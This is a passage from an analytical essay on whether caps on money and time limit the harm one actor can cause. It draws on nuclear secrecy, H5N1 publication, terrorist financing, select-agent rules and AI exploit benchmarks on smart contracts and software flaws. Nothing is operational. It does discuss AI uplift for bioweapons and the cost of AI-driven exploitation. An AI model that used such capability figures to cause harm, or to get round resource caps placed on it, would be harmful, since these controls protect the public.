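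Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember decisions that seem to have mattered. Podvig notes that false alarms were common in the Soviet warning system, and hardly anyone knows who was on duty for the others. The same bias affects choke points. Software companies send out huge numbers of updates, and the public hears about the rare one that disrupts airlines. Such cases, like the official inquiries into blackouts, can't show how often a small act has a large effect. Jones and Olken avoided most of this problem by also searching for failed attempts, although newspapers may have missed some that came to nothing.

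The people in these cases had influence because of their positions, which a resource cap would not count. Petrov was on duty that night, Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59, and Schabowski spoke for a party that controlled the border. Each had spent years reaching his position, but on the day he needed no money and little time. Other people had already built the missiles and the Wall and set up the chains of command.

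Some people acquire such positions deliberately, which can be expensive. A candidate may spend years and a fortune to become president, so a cap on money and time would keep most people out of that office. But a cap does nothing about a position that an agent already holds or is given, such as being the clerk with the only key to a company's records.

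## Secrets and dangerous knowledge: case reports and a randomized trial

A clerk who has the only key to a company's records can do damage by deleting it or by reading it out over the phone. Reading it out takes a few seconds, and the clerk still has the key afterward. What happens next depends mostly on the person who heard it.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The false tweet of 2013 therefore doesn't count. Bostrom also leaves out orders, such as a dictator's command to invade a country, although giving an order takes as little effort as disclosing information.

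Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb may be all that a well-prepared team needs, and other teams learn that a bomb is possible when they hear that somebody has built one.

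An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so a person looking for the best one faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task". If one of 1,000 published methods is dangerous and can be found only by testing them one by one, the search takes about 500 tests on average. A commentator who narrows the list to ten reduces the average to five or six without revealing anything new.

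Bostrom's typology describes how a disclosure could do harm, but he did not try to establish how common or serious these harms are.

Publishing is close to the extreme case of a small act with a large effect. Posting a page costs about the same whether ten people read it or ten million, and readers make further copies at their own expense. The author can't take the page back, because deleting the original leaves the copies, and trying to suppress the information can attract more readers. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Readers also supply the money, equipment and labour needed to act on the information.

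Unlike the button that ruins the world, however, a published page does nothing until a reader acts on it.

### Physicists who kept quiet

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If the neutrons from each split caused more than one further split, the reaction would grow like an epidemic with R above 1. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, tried to keep such results from Nazi Germany. He wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to exchange their papers privately and delay printing them. Leading physicists in Britain and the United States agreed, as did the editor of the American journal *Physical Review*.

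Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not join the secrecy pact. They doubted that everyone would keep to it, and as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. A news agency had also given them the false impression that Americans had already announced the main result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and according to Weart this prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

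A second attempt in 1940 went better. Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was a promising reactor material. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed towards the element later named plutonium. In June, two physicists at Berkeley nevertheless published the first step of Turner's route, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks, the committee had complete control over what American journals published on the subject, without government help. Many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in the April 1946 issue of *Physical Review*, as APS News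 (2024) recounts.

Historians disagree about what this achieved. Weart wrote that if Fermi's carbon value had appeared in print, the course of the Second World War "might conceivably have been changed." German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) translates the German reports, recalculates the measurements and reaches a different conclusion about the German decision. By February 1942 the German army knew that its graphite contained small impurities, but it considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. The best German graphite had more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any that Fermi's group considered. Germany had also stopped receiving American petroleum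 coke, the raw material for the purest graphite, in January 1940. The Americans succeeded only after finding an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and taking over a large manufacturer's production capacity.

The Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon works, but they would still have had to obtain some. This makes Weart's claim about Germany unlikely, though Park and colleagues do not assess the censorship itself. Their evidence also doesn't cover Weart's suggestion that publication might have redirected the Soviet and British teams.

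According to The New York Review of Books (1995), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly inferred that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The letter may have made no difference, since it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

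### What Moscow did with a secret report

By then, Soviet intelligence had a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, which was far more useful than Flerov's inference. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 through a Soviet agent. Soviet officials did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security services, suspected a trap.

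Stalin approved a small atomic project in September 1942. Holloway estimates that it employed about a thousand people, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium.

The agent's leak used almost no resources, while the Soviet state had to supply hundreds of thousands of workers. The state also had physicists who could judge whether the intelligence was sound, and Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly. Hiroshima changed the scale of the programme by showing everyone that the bomb worked and confronting Stalin with a rival who had one. In Bostrom's terms, the public demonstration created an idea hazard, and it influenced the programme's size more than the secret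 data did.

The Soviet team also learned from Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official American publication of 1945 that recounts the physicists' attempts at secrecy.

### The influenza papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin separately produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

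Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that a hostile group or careless laboratory would use them. Printing a shortened version and giving the full one to people with a good reason to see it might have satisfied both sides, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for stopping them from passing it on.

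In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's main findings. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

Nobody has publicly linked any harm to the papers. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few groups could have used them at the time, and a disaster with a small annual probability would probably not have happened yet. The dispute also shows how early a secret has to be contained. Fouchier had described his results at a conference three months before the board made its recommendation, so the board could still protect the data but not the idea. Worldwide news coverage of the dispute then drew far more attention to the work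 than two technical papers normally get.

### One password

The leaked secret in the Colonial Pipeline case was a single password. Colonial, whose pipeline carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, discovered on 7 May 2021 that criminals had locked files on its computers and were demanding a ransom. It shut the pipeline for five days and paid the criminals about $4.4 million, of which the US government later recovered about $2.3 million.

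The criminals had entered through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Investigators found the password in a collection of leaked passwords online, so an employee may have used it on another website that hackers had broken into. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the password was complicated.

Most of the effect came from other people's actions. The criminals reached the company's business computers but are not known to have touched the equipment that moves the fuel. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and worried drivers then emptied thousands of filling stations. The criminals already had the software and organization to exploit access to a network, so without this password they might well have attacked a different company.

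The owner of a leaked password can make it worthless by changing it, which isn't possible with a scientific fact such as how uranium behaves. But the owner has to know about the leak, and the criminals had been in Colonial's network for about a week before they revealed themselves.

### When anyone can release it

Secrets usually have several holders, and one of them is enough to release the secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed groups in which each member can take some step alone and everyone wants the common good. Each person estimates the value of the step, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, the people who take it are those who overestimate its value. When each of N independent people has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability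 that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 100 scientists know a dangerous result and each has a 1 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Halving each person's chance lowers this only to 39 percent. To bring the group's risk down to 1 percent, each scientist's chance would have to be about one in 10,000.

The problem appears in much smaller groups when errors of judgment are larger. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the typical error is as large as the harm. One person acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time, a group of four about half the time, and a group of ten about 82 percent of the time.

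Their historical examples include Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The failed pact of 1939 had a similar weakness, because it needed everyone's cooperation and so a single team could end it.

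The risk is 63 percent only if the scientists decide independently. If they all follow the same adviser, it is the adviser's 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position discuss the decision, defer to the group or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Breit's committee did something similar when it took the decision away from individual physicists.

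Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that real people behave like the model. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously and largely avoid the problem. Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar result for ideal reasoners, but only if those reasoners know roughly how many others face the same choice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support the principle of conformity. A rule that stopped everyone from disclosing information alone would also stop whistleblowers who expose fraud.

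### Knowledge that doesn't fit on a page

All of this assumes that someone who obtains dangerous information can use it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that information alone is rarely enough. She interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American biological weapons programmes and compared them with smaller programmes. Much of the necessary skill was tacit. People learned it through practice and from experienced colleagues, and could not fully write it down. Teams that received documents from elsewhere often struggled to reproduce the results. Secrecy made this worse because it kept specialists from talking to one another.

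The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, however, killed 13 people and injured thousands.

Case histories can't measure how much an additional source of information helps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this with a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

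The participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and the trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers had access to the AI models without the developers' usual safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

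The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI help completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and with only nine successes the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

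They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with a modest reduction. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Participants with AI help did get further through the work, with higher completion rates than the other participants on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

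The trial partly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the central tasks even though they had a stocked laboratory and internet access. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters more than reading about it. But 55 percent of the internet group managed to grow human cells, a task that was supposed to depend on skills people normally learn from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge is apparently easier to learn from videos than experts had assumed.

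Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so the trial probably overstates what a novice could do alone. But it used the leading AI models of mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

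AI developers' assessments of newer models are more worrying, but they measure something different. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "High" in biology, a category for systems that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It had classified earlier models the same way as a precaution, without definite proof that they had reached that level. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

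Anthropic's statement concerns people who already have money and equipment, while the trial tested beginners, so the two do not contradict each other. Experts can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Both assessments are companies' judgments of their own products, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### How far recipients' limits protect us

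The harm a disclosure can do depends on what its recipients can do with it, and hardly at all on what the speaker spent. The British report had almost no effect in Moscow in 1941 but became far more useful after 1945, when Stalin assigned a large workforce to the problem. Recipients' limited means protect people well when the harmful use takes rare skills, a large team or materials that are hard to get, as in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases.

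It protects them poorly when the recipient is a state, and hardly at all when the harmful act is as easy as logging in. The number of recipients also matters, because the harm is limited by what the most capable one can do. The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 100 groups independently try to use a published method and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63 percent.

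More people can also become able to use a method after it is published. A method that only a few dozen laboratories could use in 2012 may be usable by thousands of people once equipment becomes cheaper and AI systems can help with the parts that used to need an expert. The author can't withdraw it by then, so anyone deciding whether to publish has to consider what future readers will be able to do, as well as present ones. Where the harmful use still needs a physical material, governments can limit how much of it anyone may have.

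## Quantity limits already used in law and regulation

A law that limits how much of something a person may have works like a resource cap, because the officials who write it assume a smaller amount can do less harm. Officials have made that assumption for some dangerous things and rejected it for others.

### Toxins and the organisms that make them

The United States keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", biological materials that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government, control access and keep records. For nine of the toxins, *HHS select agents and toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes a researcher, doctor or company from these duties as long as they never hold more than a set amount of each toxin. The largest of these amounts is 10,000 times the smallest.

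Living organisms have no such exclusion. A laboratory with one tube of a listed bacterium has to register, just like a laboratory with a thousand. Exclusions for organisms depend on factors such as whether they are dead or whether officials have judged a weakened strain safe enough.

The list includes both botulinum toxin and the bacteria that produce it. A laboratory may keep a small amount of the toxin without registering, but it must register to keep any amount of the bacteria. Both can cause botulism, so the severity of the disease can't explain the difference. The rules also cover DNA that cells could use to make a listed toxin, with no minimum amount.

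The likely reason is that organisms multiply and toxins do not. Federal Register (2017), which explains a revision of the rules, defines "non-viable" organisms, which are exempt, as those unable to replicate. With enough nutrients, a bacterium that divides every hour has about 17 million descendants after a day. A limit on how much of an organism a laboratory holds today therefore does not limit how much it could hold tomorrow.

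The Department of Homeland Security set the toxin amounts by modelling how many people a misused quantity could expose to a harmful dose. It chose amounts for which the modelled number was below 10, or below 100. In effect, it calculated a ceiling f(B) and judged it low enough to accept.

That ceiling depends on the models, and it applies to each holder separately, so a hundred people could each stay within the limit and pool what they have. The rules therefore require suppliers to record who receives the toxin and why they need it, and to report suspicious activity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* (2016) explains that these checks also cover laboratories that hold too little to register.

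For organisms, the equivalent limit is zero, which is hard to verify. In 2015 the US Department of Defense accidentally sent out samples of anthrax bacteria that may still have been alive, because its method of killing them had failed. When officials tightened the rules, laboratories asked whether even one living cell was allowed to remain. Officials replied that no test could prove that none remained, and that they expected the risk to be "as low as realistically possible".

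US law also makes officials consider how contagious an agent is. In *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), CDC, the US public health agency, proposed removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals, from the select agent list. One commenter objected that a low dose can infect a laboratory worker. CDC agreed, but replied that infected people very rarely pass the disease on, that few die and that antibiotics work. The three species came off the list on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

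A small dose of *Brucella* can infect one person, but it rarely spreads between people, so the harm usually ends there. Contagion doesn't fully explain why organisms have no exemption by amount, because the list also includes the bacterium that causes tularaemia, which people do not catch from one another. Someone who holds a small amount of that bacterium can still grow more.

### Nuclear material

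A nuclear explosion needs a minimum mass of uranium or plutonium. In a small piece of metal, too many of the neutrons that would split further atoms escape through the surface, so the chain reaction dies out. Doubling the width of a piece gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a larger piece loses a smaller share of its neutrons, and above the critical mass the reaction grows.

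A limit on the quantity of fissile material can prevent a nuclear explosion, even though the explosion is a chain reaction, because the material does not multiply as the neutrons do. Someone who has half the material for a bomb will still have half next year unless they obtain more, and making more requires industrial plants that few organizations other than states can build.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, measures this material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors use these figures to decide how much missing material they need to be able to detect,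 but the figures do not limit what a state may own.

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the figures were several times too high because a skilled designer could make a weapon with much less. Such an error matters more for bombs than for toxins. Twice as much toxin might poison about twice as many people, but a little more plutonium can make the difference between no nuclear explosion and a destroyed city. Lowering the figures would make inspections more demanding and expensive.

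The physicist Marvin Miller raised another difficulty, measurement error, in 1990. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors have to add cameras, seals and other checks, because the accounts alone could not show that enough material for a bomb was missing.

Counting also misses undeclared material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors confirmed that its declared material was in place. In 1990 it also began a crash project to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel, which it planned to divert between inspections. Even an accurate count would have helped only if other countries had learned of the diversion in time to act.

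### Money

Controls on terrorist financing are the closest legal equivalent of a spending cap. Governments freeze accounts, ban donations to listed groups and require banks to report suspicious transactions. They originally hoped that groups without money could not carry out large attacks.

Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, estimated that the plot cost al Qaeda $400,000 to $500,000. Al Qaeda was raising about $30 million a year, so the plot took less than 1 percent of its income over the nearly two years of preparation. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the staff's conclusion that if one source of funds had dried up, al Qaeda "could have easily found enough money". The hijackers sent back about $26,000 shortly before the attacks.

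The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. In 2002 New York City's comptroller estimated that they cost the city $83 billion to $95 billion, or around $200,000 for every dollar al Qaeda spent. The hijackers' money went mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses, and the aircraft and fuel belonged to the airlines. If al Qaeda had been willing to give up all its other spending first, its income would have had to fall by about 99 percent before it could no longer afford the plot.

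Most plots cost far less. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, the best-documented of 110 known cells.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Police stopped it before any spending | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
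| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Three quarters of the plots therefore cost less than $10,000. Excluding the three plots that involved no spending and the two whose cost Oftedal could not estimate, the share is 27 out of 35, or 77 percent. Both figures somewhat overstate how cheap terrorism is, because the estimates leave out living costs and, for disrupted plots, include only what the cell had already spent.

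Money did make some difference to the scale of attacks. The cheapest used knives or an axe and hurt few people, while the three most expensive plots included the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed about 190. But according to the British government's official account, the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, cost less than £8,000. A $20,000 cap on each cell's spending would still have allowed that attack and most of the others in the table.

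A cap is also hard to impose when people fund themselves. Nearly half of the cells Oftedal studied were entirely self-financed, most often from wages and savings. These cells carried out 53 percent of their plans, compared with 21 percent for cells with outside support. The difference doesn't show that outside money makes a plot fail, because self-financed cells tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, and they had no financial connection to known terrorists that could lead police to them. Bauer and Levitt's *Funding in Place* (2022) describes a wider shift towards local funding, in which organizations also live off the territory they operate in. Some critics have concluded that the traditional controls are no longer very useful.

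Oftedal's sample can't settle that, because it omits anyone who gave up for lack of money before a plot took shape. Almost a third of the cells had money problems. For instance, several members of a network that planned to attack the US embassy in Paris could not afford to travel to Afghanistan for training.

Defenders of the controls also argue that tracking money helps investigators. Roth and colleagues found that completely cutting off al Qaeda's money was "essentially impossible", but that tracking it was a very effective way to find its members and disrupt plots. The 9/11 Commission likewise compared starving terrorists of money to catching one kind of fish by draining the ocean, and recommended following the money instead. The US Treasury credits its programme for tracking international bank transfers with helping to prevent or investigate several of the plots in Oftedal's sample, though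 it has an interest in the programme's reputation. This benefit comes from the records that spending leaves, so it would exist even if the controls did not reduce spending. It is smaller for a cell that lives on ordinary wages and buys ordinary goods.

Another defence of limits on terrorist funding is that a sustained campaign costs much more than one attack. Before 2001, al Qaeda paid the Taliban about $20 million a year for shelter in Afghanistan, and it also paid for training camps and supported its members' families. The 9/11 Commission reported that capturing or killing a few people who raised and delivered money had reduced al Qaeda's funds and made the remaining money harder to move. European cells used camps and propaganda that larger organizations paid for, so a shortage of money in those organizations could weaken later attacks even if each attack remained cheap.

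Oftedal found that a smaller share of terrorist cells received support from other terrorists after 2001, and thought tougher financial controls were a likely reason. But al Qaeda also lost its base in Afghanistan that year, and the data can't separate the two possible causes.

### When officials trust a limit on amount

Officials rely on quantity limits when the limited material does the harm itself and its holder cannot easily get more. Toxins and plutonium meet both conditions. Living organisms don't meet the second, because their holder can grow more, and a contagious one also spreads without the holder's help, as the outbreak data showed. Money doesn't meet the first, because attackers only use it to buy what sets off the harm, and the damage comes from aircraft, crowded trains and other people's reactions.

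Officials made these choices carefully. They had modelling that private researchers could not easily repeat, and they had to answer objections in public. When they raised the exempt amounts of toxins in 2017, ten comments supported the increase and five opposed it, some because larger amounts could help someone planning to misuse them.

But officials also weigh convenience. Of the comments on removing *Brucella* from the list, 286 asked officials to remove one species to make research easier, including work on livestock vaccines. An exemption can therefore mean that officials thought the risk was worth taking, even if it wasn't negligible.

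Nobody has tested quantity limits in a controlled comparison, for example by letting half of a country's laboratories keep small cultures of dangerous bacteria without registering, then comparing accident rates between the two halves. Few people are publicly known to have misused toxins from exempt laboratories, but few may have wanted to. Exemptions for small amounts were also irrelevant to some attacks. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory who had authorized access to the bacteria.

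The usual caps on an AI agent's money and computation resemble the financing controls more than the toxin limits. An agent can use money and computation for many different actions, including some that need very little of either. Regulatory experience better supports limiting an agent's access to particular dangerous materials than relying on a small budget to keep it harmless.

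## AI agents: what tests and incident reports show about cost and effect

The comparison between caps on AI agents and controls on terrorist financing assumes that an agent can do a lot of damage with very little money. Since late 2025, AI developers and a British government institute have published figures that help check this. In the tests, agents achieved a lot per dollar when somebody had already picked out a vulnerable target, and much less when they had to find one.

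### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. It holds money and pays it out according to its code, without anyone approving the payments. The ledger shows how much each contract holds, so researchers can calculate how much a stranger could take by exploiting a mistake in the code. Thefts of this kind are common. In November 2025 a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies.

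In a December 2025 study from a joint project of Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the abilities of AI agents in dollars. They collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and made a private copy of the blockchain for each. An agent then had an hour to find a flaw and take the money. Ten AI models tried each contract up to eight times. Together they exploited 207 of the contracts, for simulated losses of $550.1 million.

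Some of the models might have read about the thefts during training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The three strongest models exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92 percent of that sum. None of the researchers' several measures of an exploit's complexity predicted how much money it took. That depended mainly on how much of other people's money the contract held.

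The benchmark leaves out the cost of finding a contract worth robbing, because thieves had already found the ones it uses. Xiao and colleagues therefore didn't calculate a profit from it. Instead, they ran another test on contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain in six months of 2025 and kept the 2,849 that issued a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had published their code and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

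GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each examined every contract once. Both found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in provider fees, leaving a profit of $218.

| | Contracts already robbed | New contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 405 | 2,849 |
| Exploited | 207 (51%) | 2 (0.07%) |
| Average loss per exploited contract | $2.66 million | $1,847 |
| Average loss per tested contract | $1.36 million | $1.30 |

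The averages in the last row differ by a factor of about a million because the agents were about 730 times as likely to succeed on a contract that thieves had already robbed, and each success was worth about 1,400 times as much. Some of the difference in success rate comes from the ten models and eight attempts in the benchmark, but most of it must come from the choice of contracts.

For the new contracts, the ratio of effect to cost is also very large if only the successful runs are counted. A GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average, so two runs cost about $2.44. The two successful runs returned $3,694, about 1,500 times that. With the 2,847 unsuccessful runs included, each dollar spent returned $1.06.

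As with outbreaks, a spending cap would have made a theft less likely but no smaller. For $100, an agent could examine about 82 of the 2,849 contracts. If it picked them at random, it would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the two with a flaw. The size of the theft depended on the date. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 in the test, but it would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

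Other people were searching for flaws too. Someone with good intentions used one of the flaws to move the money to safety and return it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a thief independently used it to take about $1,000. If an agent had taken that money first, it would mostly have changed who got it, so its impact would have been less than the full amount. If many people search the same public code, valuable flaws that are easy to find probably don't last long, and the return on an ordinary search may stay close to its cost. Two flaws are too few to confirm this.

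Searching is also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models, which Anthropic released over just under six months. The typical number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2 percent according to their text and by 65.8 percent according to their chart's caption, so a fixed budget paid for about three times as many exploits at the end as at the start. If the whole search had cost two thirds less and found the same two flaws, the profit would have risen from $218 to about $2,500. However, the researchers measured the fall on contracts that had a flaw, while nearly all the money in the search went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

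The simulated dollar amounts leave out several obstacles that a real thief would face. Each agent started with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, which in the case of Ether were worth more than a billion dollars throughout 2025. A tight cap on trading funds might have prevented some of the exploits, although real thieves can often borrow large sums for a single transaction. The simulation also had no rival thieves and no owners who might notice and react, and the agents did not have to turn the coins into ordinary money without getting caught.

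*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported how models did on contracts from 12 later thefts. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, exploited all 12 for a simulated $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next model. That total can't be compared directly with the $4.6 million that earlier models took, because the contracts were different and held different amounts. The researchers noted that simulated takings had been doubling every 0.7 months since late 2025, but with so few contracts, a model's total depends heavily on whether it solves one or two of the richest. They gave no cost for these runs and didn't repeat the search among contracts without known flaws, so the return of $1.06 per dollar may be well out of date.

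### Searching old software

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave only about 50 organizations access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, describes what the model had found in the previous weeks and what some of the searches cost.

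In one search, the researchers ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They asked the model to focus on a different file each time, starting with the files that seemed most likely to contain flaws. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The whole search cost less than $20,000.

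The search therefore cost roughly 400 times as much as the run that succeeded, though this ratio is approximate because both prices are upper limits. Carlini and colleagues noted that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. But the full $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this one flaw, since the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost at most about $500 on average.

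How much an agent must spend depends on what it already knows. With a $50 cap, an agent searching all of OpenBSD could afford only two or three average runs and would have had a few chances in a thousand of finding this flaw, but one that already knew which file to read could have found it within the cap. Picking one run out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, which fits in a short message. This is consistent with the theoretical argument that a cap on search protects people only until somebody shares the result.

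In another search, several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others. The researchers thought the flaw would be hard to use in an attack, so finding a flaw cheaply doesn't always mean an agent can do harm cheaply.

Turning a flaw into a working attack used to be the harder step. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning. A resource limit that allows little harm with one model may therefore allow far more with the next.

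Tests with fixed limits show more directly that models given the same time or number of turns can get very different results. Cheng and colleagues reported results from ExploitGym, a benchmark by university researchers. In its basic version, a model has two hours to exploit one of 898 known flaws, with some protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. In another university benchmark, ExploitBench, each model had 300 turns to exploit a known flaw in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model did so under the same conditions. Both benchmarks supply the flaw, so they leave out the cost of finding it.

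The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie questioned how representative the published successes are. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they argued that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes." Anthropic hadn't said how often the model reports flaws that don't exist. Other researchers had found that AI models that catch nearly every real flaw also tend to report flaws in correct code. If people have to check thousands of false alarms, a search costs much more than the model's fees.

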